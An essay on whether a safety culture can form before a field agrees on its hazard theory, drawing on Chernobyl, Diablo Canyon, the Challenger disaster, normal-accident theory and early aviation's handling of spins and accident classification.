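# Whether a Safety Culture Can Form Before a Field Agrees on Its Hazard Theory

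## What are a safety culture and a hazard theory?

Safety culture, a term from the nuclear industry, means the shared attitudes and working arrangements by which an organisation gives safety the attention it warrants, even when this conflicts with schedule or profit. A hazard theory is an account of what harm can occur, how it happens, how likely it is and what prevents it. Aviators, doctors and reactor engineers all adopted safety routines while the experts among them still disagreed about the dangers. One would expect the theory to come first, since people can hardly guard against a danger they have not identified. Leaders and staff at the companies that develop the most capable AI models now similarly disagree about whether an AI system could come to pursue aims its developers never intended, with catastrophic results.

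The Chernobyl accident, which gave safety culture its name, shows how hard it is to say whether the culture or the hazard theory comes first. In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff at the nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine used the Unit 4 reactor to test whether a turbine generator, spinning down after losing its steam, could power essential equipment during a blackout until the diesel generators took over. Electrical specialists had proposed the test and supplied the procedure. An expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, reviewed the accident that summer. Its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) states that people had presumed an electrical test could not affect the safety of the reactor, and that this seemed to be why the test's safety side got so little attention.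 The test went ahead without formal approval from the station's own safety group. During the preparations, the reactor's power dropped far below the planned level, and the operators pulled out most of the control rods to bring it part of the way back. In that state, more steam in the core increased the reactor's power, which in turn produced more steam. Soviet experts calculated that power reached 100 times its normal level within four seconds.

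So the staff did have a hazard theory and acted on it, but the theory was wrong, and their attention to safety was misdirected as a result. This looks like a strong argument for getting the theory right first.

The reviewers, however, had no settled theory. They drafted their report in a week and warned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct. They still concluded that written procedures needed the support of a "nuclear safety culture", and the IAEA's director general wrote that action "need not and should not wait for the further assessments that are to come". In 1986 the panel had relied on the Soviet account, which put almost all the blame on the operators. After further assessments, in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), it shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design, above all to control rods with graphite ends, which could briefly add power when operators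 inserted them to shut the reactor down. What had started the surge was still "not known for certain". The panel kept its finding about safety culture and extended it from the plant to the whole Soviet nuclear industry. It had recommended a safety culture before it understood the mechanism of the accident, though by then nobody could doubt that such an accident was possible.

### Two definitions

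The 1986 report used the phrase without defining it. The same panel, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), supplied a definition in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists call INSAG-4. INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety issues at a nuclear plant overriding priority and "the attention warranted by their significance".

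A safety issue is significant only in light of some view of what could go wrong. A valve that sticks one time in a hundred may be a nuisance or an emergency, depending on what it protects. INSAG accepted this and wanted training to go beyond procedures, so that staff would understand the consequences of their mistakes. Otherwise, it wrote, issues might not get the attention they deserved "out of lack of comprehension of the risks involved".

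The IAEA group did not say whose view of significance counts. If true significance counts, nobody can tell whether an organisation has a safety culture until somebody has the hazard theory right. If the staff's beliefs about significance count, the Chernobyl test crew might qualify as having a safety culture, which is absurd. The most sensible reading is probably that what counts is the significance people could have discovered by looking. This fits the group's complaint in 1992 that an independent safety analysis would surely have exposed the reactor's design flaws and that the Soviet authorities had not required enough such analysis. On this reading, a safety culture includes a duty to investigate, but the investigators need not already agree.

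The psychologist Nick Pidgeon, by contrast, defined safety culture in a way that includes shared understanding. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, quotes him describing it as a constructed "system of meaning (or shared understanding)" through which people understand the hazards of the world. By this definition, a field whose members understood the hazard in incompatible ways would lack a safety culture, however careful they were, and no historical case could show otherwise.

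However, Pidgeon (1998), in *Safety culture*, called it a paradox that culture makes safe operation possible and also lets people overlook hazards that are slowly building up. People who share one view of a danger are likely to miss the same things. Cooper (2000), in *Towards a model of safety culture*, reports Pidgeon's further argument that differing sub-cultures within an organisation are useful under uncertainty because they bring several interpretations to an emerging problem. This can perhaps be reconciled with the definition if people can share a way of talking about hazards, including what they do not know, without sharing a conclusion, in which case how much they must share is a matter of degree.

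Other definitions fall between the two, and Cooper lists several. In 1991 the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' body, defined safety culture as the beliefs about risk and accidents that all members of an organisation share, which is close to Pidgeon's definition. The UK's Health and Safety Commission wrote in 1993 that organisations with a positive safety culture have mutual trust, shared perceptions of the importance of safety, and confidence in their preventive measures. This requires people to agree that safety matters and that the precautions work, but not on how an accident would unfold or how often to expect one.

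Whether a safety culture can form before a field agrees on its hazard theory therefore depends partly on the definition of safety culture. INSAG's definition is better for examining history because it leaves the question open.

### The four parts of a hazard theory

A hazard theory covers four separate questions, so "agreement on the hazard" is too coarse a phrase. For a family with a gas boiler, the first question is existence, or whether a boiler that heats the water well can also poison the people in the house. It can, with carbon monoxide, a gas that nobody can see or smell. The second is mechanism, or how the poisoning happens. A flame short of air burns its fuel incompletely, and a blocked flue keeps the fumes indoors. The third is likelihood, or the chance of this happening in this house this winter. The fourth is remedy, which here means a yearly service, a clear flue and a carbon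 monoxide alarm.

The family can agree on some of these and disagree about the rest. One parent may put the odds at one in a thousand and the other at one in a million, and both may still want the alarm because it is cheap. They also don't need to know whether the burner or the flue will fail, because the alarm detects the gas whatever its source. The mechanism matters more when a remedy is narrow. Someone who thinks the danger is an explosion from leaking fuel may buy a methane detector, which doesn't protect against carbon monoxide. Someone who doubts that boilers can poison anyone won't buy an alarm unless a landlord or the law requires one.

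The same distinctions apply to Chernobyl. Power surges had damaged or destroyed at least three reactors before 1986, so specialists knew of the harm, but the people who prepared the test did not think their work could cause it. Experts had considered such a disaster extremely improbable. The official account of the mechanism changed within six years. Within a week of the review meeting, the panel agreed on clear responsibility for safety, reviewed procedures, and automatic shutdown as remedies.

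INSAG also listed questions that a worker with a good attitude would ask before starting a task, including what can go wrong, what the consequences could be and what should be done to prevent failures. These cover existence, remedy and, loosely, mechanism, but none concerns likelihood. INSAG did recommend that plants consult probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the odds of an accident by combining the failure probabilities of components and people, but a control-room operator could evidently behave well without a view on the result. Likelihood therefore looks like the easiest of the four parts to leave in dispute.

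### Practice, compliance and culture

A safety practice is a routine, such as a checklist, an incident report or an independent review. Compliance is carrying out a practice because a rule requires it. An organisation can have plenty of both without a safety culture. INSAG wrote in 1991 that good practices are essential but "not sufficient if applied mechanically", and that people also have to bring alertness, knowledge, judgement and a sense of accountability to them. It expected readers to object that they already did all this, so it added pages of questions for self-examination.

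At Chernobyl, the staff complied with a rule but showed little concern for its purpose. Before the test, they switched off the emergency core cooling system, which floods an overheating reactor with water. The 1986 reviewers thought this broke the rules. By 1992 they had learned that normal procedures did not forbid it in principle and that the chief engineer had given special approval. They also believed that it had no effect on the accident. They still counted it as a sign of poor safety culture, because the staff had left the system off for far longer than the test needed while the reactor ran at half power.

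Airlines offer evidence on a larger scale. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) noted that carriers worldwide fly similar aircraft with crews trained and licensed to similar standards. Yet in 1995 a passenger's risk of being on a flight with a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between carriers, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million. Reason attributed most of the gap to safety culture. He inferred this from the variation that the similarities in aircraft and crews leave unexplained, and he conceded that national and company resources also play a part. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that carriers with similar formal standards will be similarly safe.

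Compliance still has value. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) describes three stages that organisations tend to pass through. They first treat safety as an outside demand, then as their own goal, and finally as something everyone can keep improving. INSAG members later added, in the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture*, that the last stage requires rule-following and sound engineering. They also warned that staff who see no reason for a rule will start to work around it, and that this habit can spread to vital rules.

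Reason went further and argued that practice can produce belief. Managers can rarely change adults' values on purpose, but they can change what people do at work, and "using and doing" lead in time to "thinking and believing". If he is right, a field could adopt safety routines while its members still dispute the reasons for them, and acquire the attitudes later. It could also keep the routines and never acquire the attitudes, and the presence of a checklist would not show which had happened.

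### Five markers

INSAG coined the term "safety culture" in 1986. Reason thought the idea was older, but traced it back only to 1980. Engineers and doctors of earlier decades left no statements about their safety culture, so any judgement of it has to rest on what they did. Accident records alone are a poor guide because, as Cooper notes, a company's figures can improve when a bonus scheme discourages people from reporting injuries. Treating every disaster as proof of a bad culture is also a mistake, because it makes the idea impossible to test. The sociologist Susan Silbey complained that people who talk about safety culture often use little of the theory that sociologists have built around the concept.

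Because attitudes cannot be seen, INSAG looked for visible signs of them. Five markers drawn from its advice are specific enough to look for in older records.

| Marker | Evidence that counts | Chernobyl, as the IAEA group described it in 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open reporting of failures | People disclose errors and near misses, and managers do not punish honest ones | Staff did not know the causes of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad |
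| A questioning attitude | Staff ask what could go wrong and challenge unsafe work, whoever is doing it | Operators took the disabling of protective systems lightly |
| Authority to stop work | Someone has halted a job over a reasonable doubt and had managers' support | Unable to reach the planned power, the crew changed the test on the spot |
| Resources that survive schedule pressure | Staff, time and money for safety hold when work runs late | Regulators could not counter the pressure for production |
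| Learning that changes practice | A finding leads to a new design, rule or habit | Tests at the Ignalina plant revealed the control-rod flaw in 1983, and nobody corrected it |

Organisations can fake some of these more easily than others. A reporting form is weak evidence that people report problems. INSAG cited research that near misses usually outnumber real events by at least ten to one, so a plant that records hardly any is more likely to be under-reporting than to be safe. A right to stop work means little until someone has used it without suffering for it. Reason judged learning the easiest part to set up and the hardest to make work, because managers always have something more pressing to do than carry out the reform. The Ignalina case supports this, and also shows that knowing about a mechanism does not protect anyone by itself.

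None of the markers requires an agreed hazard theory. If they did, they couldn't be used to judge whether a safety culture can form before a field has one. They do require a little shared understanding of hazards, because people cannot report a failure without some common idea of what counts as one, and they won't stop work over a danger they think is impossible.

Applying a nuclear checklist from 1991 to earlier decades and other trades carries some risk of hindsight bias. But the IAEA noted in 1998 that nuclear engineers and aviators had recognised many of these features as good practice long before anyone grouped them under one name. The markers may also be unevenly spread within a field. Cooper describes organisations in which one department always assesses the risks before a job while another skirts the rules to keep production going, and differences across a whole field, with its rival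 firms and regulators, can be far wider.

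## Does a safety culture need a shared account of the danger?

Noticing or reporting a warning requires some idea of what counts as one, and ranking warnings also requires a view of how bad each could become. When a technician reports soot behind a rubber seal, for example, somebody has to decide whether it is more urgent than the forty other oddities that week. All of this depends on some kind of hazard theory, but it is less clear that everyone has to hold the same one.

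Kutsch, Siala and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, interviewed staff at a large defence organisation about how they sorted errors into near misses and accidents. This took judgement because staff had to balance looking ahead to what might happen against looking back at what already had. Two colleagues with different ideas of the danger could easily classify the same event differently.

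The sociologist Barry Turner built a theory of disasters around this problem in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). *It's time to step it up*, an article on safety investigations in healthcare, summarises his view that a disaster has an incubation period, during which people believe their organisation runs safely and ignore or miss the early signals. One of Turner's cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a tip of coal waste slid onto the village in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. The coal industry took underground safety seriously, but hardly anyone in it thought of the tips as dangerous, and earlier slides had led to no serious precautions.

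But Turner also saw, as Pidgeon did later, that a shared belief can itself cause harm. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, quotes a remark that Turner himself called a caricature, that organisations coordinate by persuading decision makers that "they will all neglect the same kinds of considerations". The coal industry's trouble was that its members agreed about tips, and it would have been better if they had disagreed.

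### Suspicion of a single account

In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that had avoided disaster despite running hazardous technology. The group chose aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. It called them high-reliability organisations, meaning that they had far fewer accidents than theory would predict.

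Karl Weick, who joined the group early on, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced the findings to five habits, one of which is a "reluctance to simplify interpretations". Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* summarises their reasoning that every organisation has to ignore most of what it sees to get work done, but the more reliable ones limit this through adversarial reviews and by cultivating several perspectives. Staff at Diablo Canyon reminded themselves that they had neither experienced nor deduced every way the plant could fail. In the troubled organisations that Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) used as a contrast, people accepted simple diagnoses.

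The political scientist Paul Schulman, who covered maintenance at Diablo Canyon for the Berkeley team, had already named this idea "conceptual slack" in 1993. Psych Safety, a guide to the research, explains the term as "divergent analytical perspectives". Departments at the plant analysed the same machinery in different ways and had to negotiate changes with one another. Colleagues who did not share a department's assumptions therefore had a chance to catch its mistakes, and Schulman thought this made the plant more reliable.

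Schulman's later work (2021) gives reason to doubt that a safety culture does better without a shared hazard theory. He points out that highly reliable organisations manage systems they understand well, from physical principles and long experience. This understanding gives them "rules of rightness", his term for an agreed framework for deciding what counts as an error. At a nuclear plant, an operator's statement that "we're operating outside of analysis" can be enough to shut the reactor down. The crew only has to agree that the plant has left the range of conditions somebody has studied, and nobody has to explain what would have gone wrong.

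He also gives likelihood a small role. The managers he describes want to rule out a catastrophe, so its possibility matters more to them than its calculated probability. On this account, people at Diablo Canyon could tolerate disagreement about mechanism and likelihood because they agreed that a disaster could happen and where the limits of safe operation lay.

### Agreement without a common reason

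The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that in much of the law, people settle on a practice without agreeing on the reasons for it. In a speeding case, for example, the prosecutor may think the state should regulate dangerous conduct firmly, while the defence lawyer thinks it already interferes too much with personal liberty. They would never reach a deal by arguing over those principles. But both can accept a smaller fine because it is a first offence, the road was empty, and the driver has apologised, so they sign a plea bargain. They have agreed on a result and a modest explanation for it without resolving how far the state should regulate conduct.

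A couple can agree to buy a carbon monoxide alarm while disagreeing about the odds of poisoning. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of lifeboats, which a ship can carry even if nobody has predicted every cause of a sinking.

People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree on what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, counts this as a second kind of incompletely theorized agreement and gives freedom of speech as an example. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) quotes an earlier example, that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. "Safety is our number one priority" is also such an abstraction. Dulac and colleagues observe that organisations often profess it and then make decisions that contradict it. An agreement that a technician may halt a job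 over a radiation reading is much narrower but more valuable.

The idea applies less well to machinery than to courts. A plea bargain succeeds if both sides accept it, but people can agree to buy a lifeboat that doesn't float. People who have no shared reason for a precaution also may not know when to change it. Roberts retells an apocryphal story about a US Army gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and no one could say why. A veteran of the previous war explained that the man was holding the horses, which were no longer there. That drill was harmless, but a crew that has forgotten the reason for a precaution could just as easily drop one that it still needs.

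### Two divided organisations

*Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) describes how Diablo Canyon handled internal differences when the Berkeley team visited in 1989 and 1990. About 125 people on site, over a tenth of the production workforce, had jobs that involved checking safety and quality. Their units reported to at least four levels of management, some of them 200 miles away in San Francisco, which made it hard for any one manager to withhold bad news. Units could earn rewards for finding lapses in groups outside their own chain of command, and some competed to do so. One of the staff told the researchers, "If it seems right, we get nervous." About 130 times a year, the plant convened a review group from the departments concerned to look for the root cause of a problem.

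The plant also answered to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which kept inspectors on site and punished a fault more heavily if NRC staff found it before the plant did. When an error turned up in an appendix to an engineering drawing that had been in storage for seven years, the NRC imposed a substantial fine and made the plant check every other drawing. Everyone felt financial pressure because each reactor earned $2.4 million a day. But an inspector who lost confidence in the managers could delay a restart for days or weeks, so candour usually cost the plant less than concealment.

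People at NASA also disagreed about how dangerous the space shuttle was. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential inquiry, known as the Rogers Commission, and wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it, he compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

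The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated the probability of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, at 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before the programme ended in 2011, and lost two crews. If every flight had carried the same independent risk, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39 per cent using the engineers' estimate of that risk and about one in a million using the managers'. The engineers' estimate of the likelihood was far closer, but it did not save Challenger's crew.

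Division seemed to help Diablo Canyon but not NASA, and the two differed plainly in how they treated an anomaly. Gas had eroded the O-rings on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. By the standard Schulman describes, this was operation outside of analysis and a reason to stop. NASA officials instead noted that the gas had eaten only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The thousandfold gap between estimates at NASA may also help explain why division did not help there, but La Porte and Thomas give no comparable estimates for Diablo Canyon, so nobody can say whether opinion there was closer.

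Officials also had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the data points used to fit it were twice the predicted value, so a ring could easily erode twice as much as predicted. NASA's rules for turbine blades in the main engines had a similar problem. The Federal Aviation Administration treated a cracked blade as a failure. NASA first adopted a version of that agency's rules, then moved towards counting only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. NASA had standards for judging safety, but it let them shift until they fitted whatever had happened on the last flight.

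NASA also handled bad news differently. The Rogers Commission found that safety staff at two NASA centres worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check. On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. Their own managers overruled them after NASA officials objected, and the people who made the final decision to launch never heard about the engineers' advice. Thiokol's head of engineering testified that the company normally had to prove the boosters would work, but this time had ended up trying to prove that they would not. By contrast, the high-reliability managers Schulman describes deliberately err on the side of caution and accept some needless shutdowns.

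Not everyone accepts that NASA was divided on the questions that mattered. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters had together come to accept the risk of erosion, one flight at a time. On her reading, Challenger resembles Aberfan. Both accounts can be true, since people can disagree widely about the odds of losing a shuttle and still share a mistaken belief about one joint. The mistaken belief was probably more dangerous than the disagreement, because it determined what people treated as a warning.

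Diablo Canyon's good performance may also owe less to its arrangements than the Berkeley researchers thought. Dulac and colleagues point out that, by the Berkeley group's own description, high-reliability organisations have nearly full technical knowledge of their work. The Shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 critical components and flew with more than 3,000 waivers, each allowing a flight despite a potential problem that was not fully resolved. Perhaps people at a well-understood plant can disagree safely because the questions still open are small. La Porte and Thomas studied only one nuclear plant and declined to generalise from it. They watched its staff for several months, which is weaker evidence than a low accident rate over decades. They also thought the staff's vigilance depended on everyone sharing a clear understanding that the technology was hazardous.

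### Safety researchers disagree too

Researchers who study accidents have no agreed hazard theory of their own. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do, because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee (interactive complexity) and trouble spreads before anyone can step in (tight coupling). He called these normal accidents. Backup devices may not help, because they add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The Berkeley group answered Perrow with examples of organisations that seemed to run similar systems with hardly any accidents.

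Leveson, Dulac and colleagues ask in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* why neither side has won. Almost any evidence can be read to support either side. Perrow can point to a plane crash, while his opponents can point to the falling rate of crashes. A history of near misses with nuclear weapons can be read as evidence of luck or of robust safeguards. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems to be loosely coupled because they had few accidents, which would make his argument circular. High-reliability research has a similar weakness. Roberts, one of its founders, concedes that most of it still starts by picking organisations that researchers already think are reliable, or should be, and that the field has no agreed definition of a high-reliability organisation. Leveson and colleagues add that air traffic control is safe because its designers kept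 it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and plenty of space between aircraft. If they are right, its safety is poor evidence against Perrow, whose argument is about tightly coupled systems.

Both camps accept that catastrophic accidents can happen, but they disagree about how they happen, how rare they can become and whether backups are a remedy. They could probably still agree on practices such as keeping aircraft well apart and taking near misses seriously. They disagree about whether to build the system at all. Perrow concluded that nobody should build it if accidents are inevitable and their consequences extreme, which Dulac and colleagues think is too pessimistic. An incompletely theorized agreement can cover how to run a dangerous plant, but it can hardly cover whether to have one, because that depends on how likely a disaster remains after everyone has taken every precaution.

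### Whose account counts?

Silbey (2009) objects in *Taming Prometheus* that talk of safety culture obscures how much more say some people have than others in whether to build a plant or launch a shuttle. Such talk describes an organisation as a community with common attitudes, although its members have different interests and unequal power. It often makes the lowest-ranking workers responsible for safety, and it presents dangerous and profitable technologies as manageable when society might do better to give some of them up.

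The objection is strong in the Challenger case. The managers may not have believed their own figure of 1 in 100,000 for the chance of failure. Feynman thought they might have quoted it to reassure the government and keep its funding coming. If they did sincerely believe it, that would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. If the first explanation is right, the two sides had a conflict of interest that looked like a difference of opinion, and a better discussion of the evidence would not have ended it.

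Even so, Silbey's criticism applies best to the idea of culture as a set of attitudes in workers' heads. Other researchers put more weight on conduct. *Doing No Harm*, by Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick, describes safety culture in terms of actions that direct people's attention to safety. If the term also covers working arrangements, it includes who can overrule whom. Silbey herself suggests that structured competition and rival centres of power can make technology safer, which is a fair description of Diablo Canyon. A radiation technician there could stop a refuelling without appeal. According to industry folklore, a plant manager who lost the confidence of the NRC's resident inspector was gone within a year. Without powers like these, the departments would probably still have seen the plant differently, as NASA's engineers and managers did the Shuttle, but those differences would not have made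 it safer.

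## How did aviation act on crashes before it could explain them?

Commercial flights in the 1920s crashed so often that people could see the danger without a theory. *Book Review: Close Calls* (Downer, 2017) reports 51 fatal commercial aeroplane accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, today's airlines would have more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

Much of the early commercial flying in the United States was for the mail. According to Brady (2014), the first airmail service had no formal process for investigating accidents and seemed insensitive to loss of life. Many of its aircraft were military cast-offs. *Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026), a history thesis, adds that safety standards in early American aviation were largely informal and varied by region.

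Businesses with a stake in air transport were among those pressing the government to set standards, because they feared chaos in the skies, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.* President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. It made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, running the airways, investigating accidents and fostering the industry. MacCracken, a lawyer and former flight instructor who had helped write the Act, took charge of the department's new Aeronautics Branch. By the end of the year, he had appointed a medical director to organise examinations for pilots, lit a first beacon on an airmail route and issued rules that required licences for commercial pilots, their mechanics and their aircraft.

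None of these measures required knowing why any particular aircraft had crashed. A medical examination could catch a pilot with failing eyesight, and a beacon could help one who was lost at night. The Act's supporters also did not need to agree on why they supported it. Senator Hiram Bingham, one of its architects, saw it as a way to promote the industry as well as regulate it, while other senators cared more about the public's right to protection. This incompletely theorized agreement lasted until somebody had to decide who could read the accident reports.

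The 1929 figure comes from the rules' third year, so they did not make flying safe quickly. *U.S. Air Line Accidents* (1933) reports that American scheduled services flew 24.7 million miles in the first half of 1932 and had 67 accidents. Six of these killed passengers, or one for every 4.1 million miles. The real improvement on 1929 was probably less than the apparent fourfold gain, because the 1932 count leaves out unscheduled flights and crashes that killed only crew. The figures also do not separate the effect of the rules from that of better aircraft.

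### A cure for the spin

Pilots had been acting on hazards they could not yet explain since before the First World War. In a spin, one wing loses more lift than the other and the aircraft corkscrews towards the ground. Pilots in 1912 thought this was a kind of side-slip, for which the accepted response was to steer into the turn. Airscape's *In a spin* (2015) reprints *Flight* magazine's account of how Lieutenant Wilfred Parke of the Royal Navy found a better response.

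On 25 August 1912, Parke was coming in to land on Salisbury Plain, in southern England, after a three-hour military trial when his Avro biplane fell into a spin. He opened the throttle, pulled the elevator lever back against his chest and pushed the rudder to the left, into the turn, but none of this helped. The spin threw him outwards so violently that he grabbed a strut, and he realised that the rotation was a bigger problem than the dive. About 50 feet from the ground, he pushed the rudder hard to the right. The aircraft straightened out at once and flew on.

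Parke based his remedy for the spin on what he had felt in the previous few seconds, while the accepted remedy had come from a wrong theory of the mechanism. After landing, he worked out a basic procedure with the editor of *Flight* and two leading pilots, and the magazine published it within a week. They had a rough idea of why it worked, but nobody had measured a spin.

The procedure spread slowly, according to Evan Hadingham's 2012 history of the spin for HistoryNet. In 1914, the Australian pilot Harry Hawker, apparently unaware of it, steered into a spin and survived only because trees cushioned the crash. The next day, he deliberately spun another aircraft and recovered. In 1916, the test pilot Frank Courtney got into a spin at Farnborough, home of the British government's aircraft factory, remembered Parke and reversed the rudder. His colleague Frank Goodden then ran tests that added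 another step, centring the stick and pushing it forward. By 1917, British flying instructors were routinely learning spins. That August, the German pilot Paul Strähle got out of one by following an English article he had read the day before, although German pilots believed that machines like his could not recover. He recalled that "everyone was spinning merrily" within a week.

The scientific explanation of spins came at about the same time as the training. In the summer of 1917, the physicist Frederick Lindemann made more than a dozen flights at Farnborough, spinning his aircraft over a pinhole camera that tracked its path and memorising the instrument readings. The March 1918 report described the wings as stalled throughout the spin, meaning that they met the air at so steep an angle that steepening it further reduced their lift. A wing that starts to drop therefore meets the air more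 steeply, loses more lift and goes on dropping, while the rising wing gains lift, which keeps the aircraft rotating. Opposite rudder slows the rotation, and pushing the stick forward reduces the angle until the wings regain their lift.

Some pilots practised the remedy for a spin before anyone could explain it, but for four years they were few. Most pilots learned it only after test pilots and flying schools took it up. A full theory took much longer. Crowe (1939), in *An Elementary Study of the Spin*, wrote that designers had learned from many experiments which features of an aeroplane were likely to make recovery difficult, but not with mathematical precision. They could still build an aeroplane that was uncontrollable in a spin unless they first tested the design in a special wind tunnel.

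The remedy also needed height, a limit that no theory could remove. Parke had fallen about 450 feet more or less out of control. Less than four months later, he turned back towards his airfield with a failing engine, stalled too close to the ground to recover, and died.

### Agreeing on a form

Sixteen years after Parke's recovery, *Aircraft Accidents* (1928) reported that tail spins were by far the most common kind of fatal accident in American aviation. The report, on how to classify crashes, came from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the federal government's aviation research body. The assistant secretaries for aeronautics in the War, Navy and Commerce departments had asked for it because their organisations used different definitions and categories, so nobody could draw sound conclusions by comparing their records. Representatives of NACA, the Army Air Corps, the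 Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics and the Aeronautics Branch met sixteen times in four months and unanimously adopted a common form.

They had agreed on how to record causes, but not on what caused crashes. The form listed immediate causes down the side, under the headings of personnel, material, miscellaneous, and undetermined or doubtful. It listed underlying causes across the top, such as a pilot's inexperience or a factory's faulty inspection. The committee called its division between personnel and material "more or less arbitrary", since somebody had designed, built or inspected every part that failed, and one could trace any defect to a human error. It counted only the people operating the aircraft as personnel, because this drew more attention to defective equipment. It also described the plan as neither final nor complete.

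The committee invented a crash to show how the form worked. Pilot John Doe is flying a seaplane at 200 feet over a point of land between a bay and the open sea when the engine stops. He can land into the wind on the sea or across the wind in the bay. He heads for the sea, but at 100 feet he changes his mind and turns back towards the bay. In the turn he holds the nose up, stalls, and spins into the ground. The passenger dies, Doe is badly hurt and the seaplane is wrecked. Doe is an experienced pilot and has flown 30 hours in the past month. The engine stopped because a tooth had broken off a gear in the ignition system, at a crack that an inspector could have seen.

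| Share of the accident | Immediate cause | Committee's reasoning | Underlying cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Pilot's poor technique | He kept pulling the nose up when he should have sensed the stall | Temporary poor reaction |
| 35% | Pilot's error of judgement | He lost height while wavering between sea and bay | Temporary poor reaction |
| 25% | Failure of the ignition system | The cracked gear tooth broke | Faulty inspection at the factory |

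The committee gave Doe 75 per cent because he had two chances to land safely and took neither. It called the split between technique and judgement "as near an approximation as can be arrived at", though it is hard to say what the numbers approximate. If the gear had held, there would have been no emergency, and if Doe had not stalled, the passenger would probably have lived. The crash would not have happened without both failures, so an engineer could not measure one as three times as much of a cause as the other. The percentages record how much the committee blamed each party. Elsewhere in the report, it suggested that an avoidable accident after an engine failure might be divided equally, which would have cut Doe's share to 50 per cent.

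A cause's share of the blame is also a poor guide to how easily it can be prevented. The gear tooth has the smallest share in the table, but a factory can reject a visibly cracked part more easily than a flying school can stop an experienced pilot from hesitating at 100 feet.

Critics at the time suspected that the weights would depend on who assigned them. *A Look at Aircraft Accident Analysis in the Early Days*, by Holloway and Johnson, describes the committee's 1930 reply, which reported that each member had weighted the same six accidents alone. Their figures differed remarkably little from the average, and all of them accepted the averages as fair. This agreement is only limited evidence that the weights were objective, because the members had designed the form together and could have shared the same mistaken view of pilots. Investigators have since largely abandoned the percentages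 because, Holloway and Johnson explain, they came to doubt that anyone could objectively rank a human error against a management failure or an engineering fault. Modern agencies list causes and contributory factors without weights and usually leave the courts to apportion blame.

The form was more useful when the committee set causes aside. Sorting accidents by cause showed only that pilots' errors accounted for more than half of them, and the committee admitted that this was difficult to turn into a remedy. Sorting the same accidents by type and severity showed that more people died in spins than in any other kind of accident. Designers could then make aircraft less prone to spin, and instructors could teach pilots to avoid spins and recover from them, without anyone having to decide how much of a spin was the pilot's fault.

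The form also covered precursors, minor failures that could have grown into serious accidents. Class F was for equipment failures that had not led to an accident, such as when an engine stopped but the plane landed safely. The committee conceded that these did not strictly belong in an accident analysis, but thought they offered a way to study "potential accidents". NACA dropped the class when it revised the form in 1936.

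### Errors the form could not record

A common form let the services combine their crash counts, but it limited the causes they could record. The 1928 version listed three main kinds of underlying cause for pilot error: lack of experience, illness or physical defect, and poor reaction. It had no entry for a cockpit design that made the error more likely. A design fault counted only if a piece of equipment failed, so a lever that worked as intended did not count.

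During the Second World War, American pilots kept crashing sound aircraft on landing, especially the B-17 bomber. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, describes how the military psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the controls for the wing flaps and the landing gear were almost identical, sat side by side and were used one after the other. Pilots under stress often raised the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps. Pilots of the C-47 transport, whose two controls were further apart and worked differently, did not make this mistake, so carelessness or bad training was unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chapanis fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the landing-gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch, and the confusion almost disappeared.

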